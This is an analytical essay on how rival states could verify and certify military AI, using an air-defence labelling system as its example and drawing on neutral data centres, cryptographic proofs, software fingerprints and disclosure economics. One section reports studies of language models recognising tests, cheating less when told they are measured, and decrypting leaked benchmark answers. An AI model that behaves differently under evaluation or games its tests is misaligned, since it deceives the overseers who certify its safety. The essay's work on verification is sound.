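Since hardware needs physical protection, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a country not closely aligned with either rival. A third state or an international institution would run it. A and B would inspect all the equipment before use and monitor it afterwards, and normally nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both.

The facility would have several layers of security. Cameras, microphones and motion sensors could detect tampering without revealing what the chips were computing. Equipment at the data centre's boundary could encrypt every outgoing file with one key from each state, so that neither could read a stolen copy alone. Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

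That last right would matter a great deal to A, but A could also use it to avoid a failing result, so the certifier should not issue a certificate for a wiped test.

The plan would suit a country such as Switzerland or Singapore, which could host the building without handling the model. Harack and colleagues expect the host to gain little power over the rivals, especially if there are several centres in different countries. The host could still seize the building, which is another reason for A to want the right to wipe the memory.

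Cutting the centre off from all networks would make it much harder to hack, but A and B would want its alarms and camera feeds to reach them. Harack and colleagues leave open how anyone outside could reliably monitor an air-gapped building. A compromise would be to let out only specified signals, through equipment both states had checked.

Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, and that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year. That seems optimistic where military secrets are involved, because they also acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they call the centre's feasibility a major crux for AI verification. A's test would at least be a modest first job. A program that labels aircraft might fit on one computer in a locked room, whereas they have in mind centres that could check the training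 of the largest AI models.

With five years of serious effort, they expect rules on data-centre computing to go from unverifiable to verifiable, but for AI-enabled weapons they expect only an improvement from "very limited" to "limited". Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise countermeasures, and a test in a data centre cannot show which program the weapon is running.

### Human assessors who can send out one bit

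Some questions are hard to settle with code. For example, if the scoring program counts an error but A complains that the recording was corrupt and no real airliner could have flown that way, somebody may have to look at the recording.

Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors into the neutral data centre. A and B would approve exactly what each assessor could see. For each question, the assessor could send out a single bit, meaning yes or no. Harack and colleagues have not settled on a method for sending the bit, but one low-tech suggestion is a flag that both states could see from well outside the building.

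They give several reasons for including people. Assessors could do the testing until automatic tests are good enough, notice problems a narrow program would miss, and investigate suspicious results or complaints from B. B might also trust a person's overall judgment more than a program's.

The main argument against using a human assessor is that operators cannot wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's, so the assessor might reveal what they saw years later. As Lawfare points out, the two sides can also inspect code down to the last byte, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

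The information revealed by repeated verdicts can add up, even at one bit each. An assessor secretly working for B could use the yes-or-no answers as a code to pass on a secret. To prevent this, A and B could limit the number of questions and require the same answer from two assessors, one nominated by each side.

Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on assessors after they finish. A moderate version would ban them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. An extreme version would have them live and work for years in a place cut off from the outside world. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would be unworkable in most cases but might be worth it to save an important agreement. To make the time more useful, assessors could see the most sensitive material first and do less sensitive work afterwards. But A might still be using the air-defence system when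 the isolation ended.

People would be most useful for examining small items. An assessor could, for example, read the short converter for A's radar format and report only whether it treated every flight the same way. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could learn much from a model of many gigabytes beyond what they had already learned using software. Counting the wrong labels needs no human judgment, and A would have good reason to keep people away from that step.

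### Proving a test score without a sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could let A run the test on its own premises. A would commit to version 4.2, receive the flights, run the model and send B a proof that this model achieved the stated score on those flights. B could check the proof without seeing the model.

The technique turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations. A commits to the numbers that fill them in, and the checking procedure tests the equations at random points. If A had changed part of the calculation, the equations would almost certainly not balance, so B would not have to trust A's computer. Harack and colleagues argue that a digital check is only as reliable as all the hardware and software beneath it, with some cryptographic proofs as the one major exception.

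Researchers began with small models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an early system for decision trees, which sort data through a series of simple questions. Large language models are much harder because they do far more arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported shorter times, including for a model almost twice that size.

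| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree with 23 levels | Accuracy on 5,000 samples | 250 seconds | *VeriLoRA* |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Score on a text of 512 tokens (about a page) | 41 to 59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
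| Language model, 13 billion parameters | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The systems ran on different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues also got their time by adding up the times for separately measured parts of the proof, and a complete proof might take longer. Checking it would take less than half a second. Making the commitment takes about two minutes per billion parameters, but A would have to do this only once for each version.

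If version 4.2 had 13 billion parameters and each flight took as long to prove as a page of text, proving 2,995 flights would take about four and a half days on one chip. A could split the flights among several chips. *NanoZK* (2026) also describes a way to prove each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. Software that only labels aircraft might have far fewer than 13 billion parameters, so computing time alone probably would not rule out a proof.

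A zero-knowledge proof could still be impractical for a large language model that advised A's generals. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates these proofs as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. Proofs for the largest models would take far too long to be commercially practical. Developers have nevertheless built a provable version of one very large model, DeepSeek-V3, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes.

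*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a much faster method, which takes milliseconds because it reveals and checks only a small sample of the calculation. It would not suit A, because the sample includes some of the model's parameters and A would reveal a few more with every test.

Liang and colleagues' method has drawbacks for both states. A receives the test flights so that it can produce the proof. The intermediary could therefore never use them again, and A would learn which situations the intermediary thought worth testing. B learns the model's score, which is more than A wants to reveal. Luck and colleagues describe a version that proves only whether the model passed, and A would presumably insist on that version. The proof applies to a copy of the model whose parameters have been rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale. Rounding could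 change the label of a flight close to the threshold, so A would have to use the rounded model in its air-defence units too.

### Whether the machines could replace the third party

The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware checks "particularly attractive" where it is hard to find an auditor that everyone trusts, as it is between the United States and China. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong disagrees with the common view that rivals should rebuild trust before they cooperate. Cold War arms control used satellites and seismometers because the two sides did not trust each other, and Dong wants American and Chinese scientists to build equivalent tools for AI now.

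This argument is strong on secrecy and counting. An intermediary cannot leak a model it cannot read, or miscount errors it does not count. Both fears that Coe and Vaynman raise about third-party monitors would become less serious.

But someone would still have to build the machines, guard them and confirm that they were what they seemed to be. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software for secret back doors. It also reports that expert views on whether hardware checks could work between states ranged from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Harack, Trager and two of their co-authors took part in the discussion that informed the Board's brief, so its support for neutral data centres is not independent of theirs.

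Someone would also have to choose the test, and neither rival is a good candidate. A would pick easy flights, and B could use the test to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. In the air-defence case, B could submit 2,994 ordinary airliners and one recording of its own bomber using an airliner's transponder, with the bomber marked as civil. If version 4.2 passed, B would know that the transponder had fooled it.

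A could not catch this by reading the scoring code, because the code would not be rigged. Harack and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. B could declare the purpose and structure of its test, commit to the contents, and then face checks it had not seen in advance. The two sides could also replace some of B's flights with public ones and see whether the results changed sharply. Or people from neutral states could inspect the flights. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, since whoever did the checking would also have to be checked.

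Dong expects disputes over where test data come from and where to draw red lines to continue whatever technology is used. Dong also argues that verification must be continuous, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. A sealed facility would make repeated tests cheaper, but people would have to keep supplying it with new flights.

A and B would therefore probably still want an intermediary, but they could have it spend most of its time examining the test instead of A's model. Recordings of airliners on published routes are much less sensitive than a list of the system's weaknesses, so foreign spies would have less to steal. The intermediary would need people who understood radar and civil aviation, and both states would have to believe that it chose fairly. But A could accept intermediaries that it would never trust to guard its model.

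## Checking that the tested system is the one in the field

If the intermediary reports that version 4.2 has passed, B still needs to know whether A's evidence was honest and whether A's air-defence units use that version. Even if a sealed computer counted every error correctly, the result could mislead B if A had made the test too easy or later installed different software.

### Tests that flatter the system

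A could mislead the intermediary without forging anything. For example, it could test version 4.2 at six sites, get bad results at two, and hand over only the other four reports.

The intermediary could prevent this by making A register every test in advance, as medical journals require for drug trials. A would name the version, the conditions, the number of flights and the pass mark. It would have to report a result for each registered test or explain why there was none. A could still rehearse in private and register only the tests it expected to pass, so the registered tests should use flights that A has never seen.

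Those flights must stay secret because software can do well on a test by finding the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of web research whose answers had leaked onto the public internet. In some cases the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

Unrealistic test conditions can also make results misleading. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing a test's format can shift language models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers to real users. Similarly, a state could make its system look safer than it is in the field by testing it with new radars, rested crews and no jamming.

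A's own daily operations are a better source of test conditions. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest that a state commit to a record of everything its AI does, and that the verifier then check a random sample. A's units could similarly record their radar data and send the intermediary a digital fingerprint of each day's file. The intermediary would later replay some hours chosen at random. A could not pick the easy hours, because it would not know in advance which ones would be replayed.

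| What A might do | What the intermediary could ask for | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report only the good tests | Registration of every test in advance | A rehearses in private |
| Train the software on the test flights | Secret flights | The flights leak, or A guesses what they will be like |
| Delete or edit bad trials | Raw logs, with a fingerprint sent as A records them | A feeds false data into the logs from the start |
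| Stage easy trials | Witnesses who choose the date, site and crew | The crew takes more care than usual because outsiders are watching |

### Software that behaves differently when tested

Software can also behave better during a test than in the field. A could design it that way, or the software could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that the two cases look identical during testing, and that no finite number of behavioural tests can rule out either.

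A program that only labels radar tracks probably can't recognise a test, so B should mainly worry about deliberate cheating by A. A language model that advised A's generals might recognise a test by itself. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The problem would therefore arise whichever country was being certified.

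Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The true purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions.

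The newest models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions said that the task measured its behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about other situations.

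Anthropic looked inside its Mythos 5.2 model for signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for not reporting how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An intermediary would need to know both to correct a test result.

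A's intermediary should be free to withhold a verdict when it cannot honestly give one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research.

The certifier could also make its tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had models act as assistants on simulated AI safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use, but they did recognise the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage something. This is a difficult problem for military tests, because nobody has ordinary recordings of the situations that matter most, such as the first hour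 of a war.

If the intermediary cannot make the test realistic, it can certify a narrower claim. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. For example, the certificate could cover only the labels that version 4.2 gave to replayed recordings. This would tell B less than a prediction of how the system would behave in a crisis, but it would be accurate.

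### What can change after a pass

Even an honest result applies only to the system that the intermediary tested. A might fix a bug in the software, or retrain it because B has bought a new type of aircraft. Either change could make the system more likely to mistake an airliner for a bomber. The intermediary could at least detect these changes if it were able to read the software's fingerprint.

A change in the rules of engagement, the orders on when crews may fire, can put more airliners in danger without changing the software. Suppose version 4.2 labels 1 in 1,000 airliners hostile. In peacetime, crews have to call the aircraft by radio and wait for a senior officer, and they catch 99% of the errors, which leaves 1 airliner in 100,000 in danger. In a crisis, A lets crews fire on their own authority within a minute, and they catch only 80%. That leaves 1 airliner in 5,000 in danger, 20 times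 as many, while the software's fingerprint stays the same.

A switch to wartime mode could be worse, because it might give crews less time and also lower the threat score at which the system labels an aircraft hostile. The claim that A and B agreed on covers only peacetime settings, but airliners most need protection during crises. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and put its defences on alert.

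B would like to know whenever A switched modes, but A would not want to announce that it was preparing for war. The intermediary could instead test every mode in the software and issue a certificate only if all of them passed. It would also have to include the settings in the fingerprint, so that A could not add a new mode later. Testing every mode would multiply the number of trials, and A might be unable to pass in wartime mode at any error rate that B would accept. B would still have to trust A on the rules of engagement, because A can change them with a phone call.

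### Inspecting the software inside a weapon

Mittelsteadt warns that A could change the code immediately after an inspection, and suggests several ways to detect this. The simplest is for the inspector to record a fingerprint of the approved code and compare it with one taken at the next visit. Changing even one character of the code changes the fingerprint. A device on the weapon could also calculate the fingerprint at intervals and broadcast it, although a launcher that transmitted regularly would be easier for B to find.

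The comparison works only if the inspector can trust whatever reads the code. If A's computer calculated the fingerprint, A could program it to keep sending the old fingerprint. British engineers had a related problem with Huawei, because they could not match its installed software to the code they had read.

Equipment that inspectors bring with them can also be tampered with. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules for neutron detectors under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The inspected country could partly dismantle the detector during an eight-hour examination, and it stored the detector between visits. Inspectors then checked mainly that the detector still responded to a known radioactive source, and did little or no testing for changes to its software. A fingerprint reader would need much stricter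 checks, because A could alter it to show the expected answer.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual suggestion is to monitor the faint radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, that the weapon's computer gives off as it runs. A sensor attached to the weapon could record the normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed, without reading any code. Researchers funded by the US military used this method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. But the pattern also changes as chips age, and nearby power lines or jamming equipment, both plentiful at an air-defence site, can disturb it. Retraining might also be harder to detect than malicious software, because the retrained program could perform the same steps with different numbers.

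Harack and colleagues also propose several ways to prove that an approved model is the one in a weapon. In the least speculative, engineers load the model into the weapon in a building that both sides have inspected. The weapon's chip encrypts the model with a key that never leaves the chip, and the inspectors record the fingerprint of the encrypted file. They could later check the same weapon, or perhaps its wreckage, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that can do this yet and guess that it would take several years to develop.

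| Proposal | Access that inspectors need | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect the firing controls | The code and wiring of that subsystem | A can change them after the visit |
| Look for AI chips | The inside of the weapon | Ordinary chips can also run AI |
| Compare fingerprints | A trusted reader connected to the weapon's memory | It shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters |
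| Keep a scrambled but working copy of the code | The scrambled code | In 2021, experts could unscramble such code in about a day |
| Monitor radio emissions | A sensor attached to the weapon | False alarms, and perhaps missed retraining |
| Encrypt the model inside the weapon | A jointly inspected building, then the weapon again | The hardware does not exist |
| Lock the weapon to one model for ever | The same | A could never update it |
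| Keep sealed logs for later analysis | The logs, perhaps years afterwards | Any violation has already happened |

The logs need only existing technology. A would send fingerprints of its logs while the system was running and reveal the contents only when it chose to. If the system shot down an airliner, A could let the intermediary check what the radar had shown and which version of the system had labelled the aircraft. The fingerprints would prevent A from rewriting the records afterwards. They would not help if A had recorded false data or refused to open the logs.

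### Why data centres are easier to check than drones and missiles

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different agreements, both if they began today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
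| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The authors deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including secretive militaries and rapid progress in AI, so some agreements could be easier to verify than the table suggests.

The gap between the last two rows has several causes. An inspector learns little about what a data centre's computers are doing by walking through it, but a glance at an advanced weapon may reveal something useful. A data centre stays in one place, where both states can watch the doors, and it can store detailed records and repeat its calculations. A drone has little spare computing power or storage, may be away from its base for a long time, and spends almost all its life in the hands of the state under inspection.

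For systems that run in a data centre, the intermediary could pick past decisions at random and run them again on the certified version. Any difference would suggest that A had used another version. If A had used another version for 1% of its decisions, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those decisions. But these checks would not help B if A saved its uncertified version for the first day of a war.

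The best candidate for this kind of checking is probably a language model that advises A's generals, since it would need powerful computers and the generals could wait a few seconds for an answer. A could also move its aircraft-labelling software into a data centre, but then B could disable the whole system by cutting the connection or bombing the building. A would therefore want a backup copy at each launcher, and B would again have to inspect the launchers.

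Missiles and drones are even harder to check. A missile that chooses its own target has to carry its software, and inspectors will not see the missile again after launch unless they recover the wreckage. As Harack and colleagues suggest, a state could prove that a drone's computer is too weak for the drone to act alone. But a more powerful computer elsewhere could still send the order to fire, as long as the drone was somewhere it could receive a signal.

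### Certificates that expire before they arrive

Frequent updates are a problem even if A is honest. Suppose certification takes four months and A updates its software on the first day of every month. A submits version 4.2 on January 1, and the intermediary issues the certificate on May 1. By then A has installed versions 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6, so the certificate describes software that A stopped using three months earlier. If the intermediary immediately starts testing version 4.6, it will finish on September 1, when A installs version 4.10, so at this rate B will never have a certificate for the version in use.

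If certification takes time *T* and updates are *U* apart, the share of time for which B has a current certificate is at most

1 − *T*/*U*

or zero if *T* is longer than *U*. With one update a year, a four-month test would leave B covered for two-thirds of the time. With monthly updates, the intermediary would have to finish in three days to cover 90% of it.

An old certificate is still some evidence that a system is safe. If each update had an independent 5% chance of making the system unsafe, a system that was safe in January would have an 81% chance of still being safe after four updates and a 54% chance after twelve. Nobody knows the real risk per update, and the calculation assumes that A is not deliberately making the system less safe.

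A could solve the problem by installing each version only after it had passed. Its units would then always use certified software, but the software would be four months old. To keep releasing monthly updates, A would need four tests running at once. It would also have to wait four months to install a fix when B invented a new way to jam its radars, and no military is likely to promise that.

#### Certifying the update process

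The intermediary could certify A's update process instead of each update. For example, it could check that every new version must pass an automatic test before A's units can install it. A could then update as often as it liked.

This is convenient for A but gives B little assurance, because A could stop following the process in a crisis. A stronger arrangement would use chips that can run a model only with a licence from the testing computer. Harack and colleagues say that reliable licensing systems do not exist yet. If they did, A would worry that B could find a way to withhold licences and switch off A's air defences.

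*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems under a legally responsible person or organisation, with a way to revoke a system's authority to act. A and B could use such a register to record which version had passed and when. But A would never let an outsider revoke a weapon's authority to fire, so the intermediary should be able to cancel only the certificate.

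#### Testing each version quickly

A sealed computer that already held the scoring code might test a new version in a day or two. With a two-day test and monthly updates, B would have a current certificate about 93% of the time.

The main problem would become the supply of secret flight recordings. Twelve tests of 2,995 flights would use almost 36,000 recordings a year, about half the flights that B's airliners make past A's border in that time. There would be enough ordinary flights, but not enough with broken transponders or other rare faults. Reusing recordings would help, but A might gradually learn what they contained. A quick test of each version would still not show which version A's launchers were using.

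#### Certifying only a part that rarely changes

The most promising option is to certify a small safety component and let A change everything else. One candidate is the checkpoint that blocks any order to fire without an operator's approval. Another would be a short program that blocks fire at any aircraft flying a published airliner route at a normal speed and height with a working transponder. A could retrain its aircraft-labelling software every week without changing either component.

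A four-month examination could be worthwhile for a component that stayed the same for ten years. Inspectors could compare the component's fingerprint at launchers they chose at random, without needing to see the labelling software. They would still have to check that A had not added another route to the launcher.

B would get a narrower promise than it wanted, because the program would not protect an airliner whose transponder had failed. The program would also give B an obvious way to get a bomber past A's defences, so A would insist on an override that let its officers fire anyway. A and B would then have to agree on who could use the override, and the intermediary would have to certify that nobody else could.

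## Reporting the verdict and being believed

After the tests, the intermediary has to word its verdict so that B learns what it can rely on and as little else as possible. B then has to decide how far to believe the verdict.

### What the certificate should contain

The wording has to be exact. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, points out that a doctor can prove which medical school they attended, but not that they are "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A certificate that called version 4.2 "safe" would have the same defect. A and B could instead agree on a form like this:

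| Entry | Example | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 of B's airliners on published routes as hostile | B knows which error the test covered |
| Version | Digital fingerprint of version 4.2 and its settings | A cannot claim the pass for other software |
| Conditions | Peacetime settings, replayed recordings | B does not assume that the result holds in a war |
| Method | 2,995 secret recordings, no errors allowed | B can work out how often a bad system would pass by luck |
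| Access | "A provided everything the auditor requested" | B knows whether A held anything back |
| Expiry | After one year, or when A installs another version | B does not rely on an old result |
| Not covered | Crews' decisions, wartime mode, hidden functions | Neither state can stretch the claim later |

A and B should settle the conditions before the test, because any that the intermediary left out afterwards could point B to a weakness.

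Both states should receive the same signed text at the same time, so that A cannot hold back a bad result. Publishing it would help other countries whose airliners use the route, but A's other enemies would read it too. One compromise would be to keep certificates confidential but let either state publish one, provided it publishes the whole text.

### How far a pass should change B's mind

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that version 4.2 is safe. The intermediary passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, 95 safe and 20 unsafe would pass. So 95 of the 115 systems that pass would be safe, and a pass should raise B's estimate to about 83%.

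Suppose B also thinks there is a 20% chance that A secretly controls the intermediary and makes it pass every system. A safe system then has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2, or 96%, chance of passing, and an unsafe one has a 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2, or 36%, chance. After a pass, B's belief that the system is safe rises only to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.36), or about 73%.

| What B sees | B's belief if it trusts the intermediary | B's belief if it sees a 20% chance of A's control |
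| --- | --- | --- |
| A pass, when 20% of unsafe systems pass an honest test | 83% | 73% |
| A pass, when only 1% of unsafe systems pass an honest test | 99% | 82% |
| A fail (on the original test) | 6% | 6% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a better test cannot make up for an intermediary B distrusts. Even if no unsafe system could pass an honest test, B could not be much more than 83% confident that the system was safe while it saw a 20% chance that A controlled the result.

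A fail is as convincing as before, because an intermediary under A's control would never issue one. For the same reason, each pass should make B a little more suspicious that A controls the intermediary, and the first should raise its estimate of that chance from 20% to 30%. If the intermediary had once failed one of A's systems, B could mostly stop worrying about A's control, although A might have the intermediary fail a minor system to make later passes look honest.

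B's starting point also matters, because a certificate would help least with the rivals that most need reassurance. If B had thought there was only a 10% chance that the system was safe, a pass from the suspect intermediary would raise that to just 23%.

### What to do when a system fails

A and B could choose among three rules for a failed test.

| Who hears about a fail | Advantage | Drawback |
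| --- | --- | --- |
| Both states | B can keep its airliners away from the system | A may apply only when it is sure of passing |
| Only A | A can repair the fault in private | A can keep trying until it passes |
| Neither | There is no written "fail" for anyone to leak | A gets no finding that would help it repair the fault |

Hidden failures would make every pass weaker evidence of safety. If A could take five independent tests in secret, an unsafe system with a 20% chance of passing each one would have a 67% chance of passing at least once. A pass would then raise B's belief that the system is safe from 50% to only about 60%, even if B fully trusted the intermediary.

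A could also take a rejected system to a more lenient certifier. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies this pattern among certifiers such as academic journals, which rarely reveal what they have rejected. Authors often apply to a demanding journal first and move down after a rejection. Readers therefore suspect that papers in easier journals were rejected elsewhere, and this stigma gives authors another reason to try a demanding journal first.

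Farhi and colleagues find that secrecy about rejections appeals to each applicant but hurts applicants as a group. Forcing certifiers to reveal rejections would help applicants, but it could leave buyers knowing less about quality. B could likewise learn less if A responded by submitting only undemanding claims. A and B could prevent both problems by specifying the claims in their agreement and recognising certificates from only one intermediary.

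### Why silence gives the answer away

Even if a fail is withheld from B, B may infer it from the silence. Grossman imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty.

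Economists call this unravelling. Suppose the intermediary could certify an exact safety score from 0 to 100, and B initially considers every score equally likely. B would guess that an uncertified system scored 50, so A would certify anything above 50. B would then realise that uncertified systems scored below 50 and guess 25, so A would certify anything above 25. This would continue until only the worst systems remained uncertified.

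*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", which is justified if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. B would probably be able to tell, because its engineers would have approved the scoring code and watched the building. If B knew that version 4.2 had taken the test and saw no certificate, its estimate of the chance that the system was safe should fall to 6%, as if it had seen the word "fail". If B thought there was an even chance that A had never applied, its estimate should fall only to about 37%.

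#### When secrecy stops the unravelling

Certification costs A something, because even a pass gives away a little about the system. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, offer a general model of disclosure with such costs. If *x* is the true score, *c* is the cost of revealing it, and *P* is B's estimate for a silent system, A certifies only if *x* − *c* is at least *P*. B's estimate must in turn equal the average score of the systems that stay silent:

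*P* = average of *x* among systems with *x* < *P* + *c*

When all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, that average is (*P* + *c*)/2, so *P* = *c*. If the leaked secrets harm A as much as losing 10 points would, A stays silent about systems that score below 20, and B rates uncertified systems at 10. If the harm equals 30 points, A stays silent about systems below 60, and B rates uncertified systems at 30. At 50 points or more, nobody certifies anything and B learns nothing from silence.

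A may also stay silent because its secrecy laws forbid certification. Suppose certification is free, but B thinks there is an even chance that A's laws forbid it. If A is silent about a system, B should then rate the system's safety at about 41. If the chance is only 1 in 10, the figure falls to 24. A would therefore like B to believe that its laws are strict, while B would want A to change the laws rather than use them as an excuse.

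Bertomeu and colleagues show that the loss of secrecy from certifying does not always stop the unravelling. The unravelling stops when the best silent system is only *c* points better than the average silent one. But if a few silent systems might be catastrophically bad, they lower the average so much that the gap never gets that small, and every state prefers to certify despite the lost secrecy. B might well fear a catastrophe from a system that could start a war, so staying silent may hurt A more than it expects.

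The evidence for the model comes from companies' earnings forecasts, which contain more bad news than models with a single fixed cost allow. Companies do not face a threat from bombers, so their forecasts show little about how large A's costs would be.

A less detailed certificate might encourage A to apply. *Certification Design with Common Values*, a 2022 paper on sellers of goods of unknown quality, concludes that a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible prefers a less precise signal, because more sellers then get certified. B might similarly learn more if A submitted ten systems for a simple pass mark than if A submitted only one for an exact score.

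Telling both states when a system fails seems best, since B would probably work it out anyway. A could get a short period, perhaps 60 days, to submit a repaired version before B heard the result. A would have to stop using the failed version near B's airliners during that period, because the delay would otherwise put passengers at risk.

### Whether B should believe a peace-loving neutral

Even an intermediary that takes no orders from A might lie. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that a neutral mediator who mainly wants peace has a strong reason to deceive.

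In Kydd's model, two states bargain over territory. One is content with the present division and does not know whether the other would fight to change it. A mediator has some information about this, though the information may be wrong. If the mediator says the other state will fight, the contented state offers more and war becomes less likely. If the mediator says the other state will not fight, the contented state offers less and war becomes more likely.

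The mediator gets β*x* from a peaceful deal, where *x* is the contented state's share and β measures the mediator's bias towards that state. It loses *c* if there is war. If β is zero, the mediator doesn't care how the deal is split and wants only to avoid war, so it will warn of war whatever it believes. The contented state knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator with a positive β dislikes unnecessary concessions, so the contented state can believe its warning. The bias must not be too strong, or the mediator will advise against concessions even when they are worth making.

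Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig later admitted sympathising with Britain. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin had more success persuading Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the Russians' warning of a ground invasion because Russia was on Serbia's side. Two cases are not much evidence, and Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts both Russia's loyalty to Milosevic and the importance of the threat.

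The same reasoning applies to A's certificate. An intermediary that cared only about peace would want B to stay calm, so it would be tempted to pass version 4.2 whatever the test showed. B should trust a pass from this intermediary no more than a pass from one that A controls.

#### Rauchhaus's reply and the meaning of "neutral"

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, concludes the opposite, that impartial mediators will generally do better than biased ones. Rauchhaus supports this with a model and a statistical study of international disputes. Kydd cites another study, in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts, so the statistics do not settle the argument.

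Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kydd's neutral mediator does not care how the two sides divide the territory, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers something between the two settlements under discussion. Kydd (2005) notes in *The Honest Broker* that the results therefore need not conflict, and that a mediator who wants only peace is ineffective in both models.

*The Honest Broker* is closer to certification because its mediator vouches for whether each side can be trusted. Kydd finds that in a single encounter, the mediator is believable only if it would rather see no cooperation than see one side exploit the other. In a simplified version, suppose the intermediary gains 1 if B rightly trusts A's system and loses *h* if B wrongly trusts it. It will vouch for the system if the chance *t* that the system is safe satisfies

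*t* − (1 − *t*)*h* > 0

If *h* is zero, the certifier will certify any system. If *h* is 4, it must be more than 80% sure that a system is safe before certifying it. With the test described earlier, it would put the chance that the system is safe at 83% after a pass and 6% after a fail, so it would report both results honestly. If *h* is 20, it must be more than 95% sure and would refuse to certify even a system that had passed.

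A and B therefore need an intermediary that would suffer if it passed a bad system, but not so much that it would fail every system. A neutral country whose airliners fly near A's border might fit. Its stake would give B a reason to believe a pass, although the same stake looked like a reason to reject a country, since A could fear it would be too cautious.

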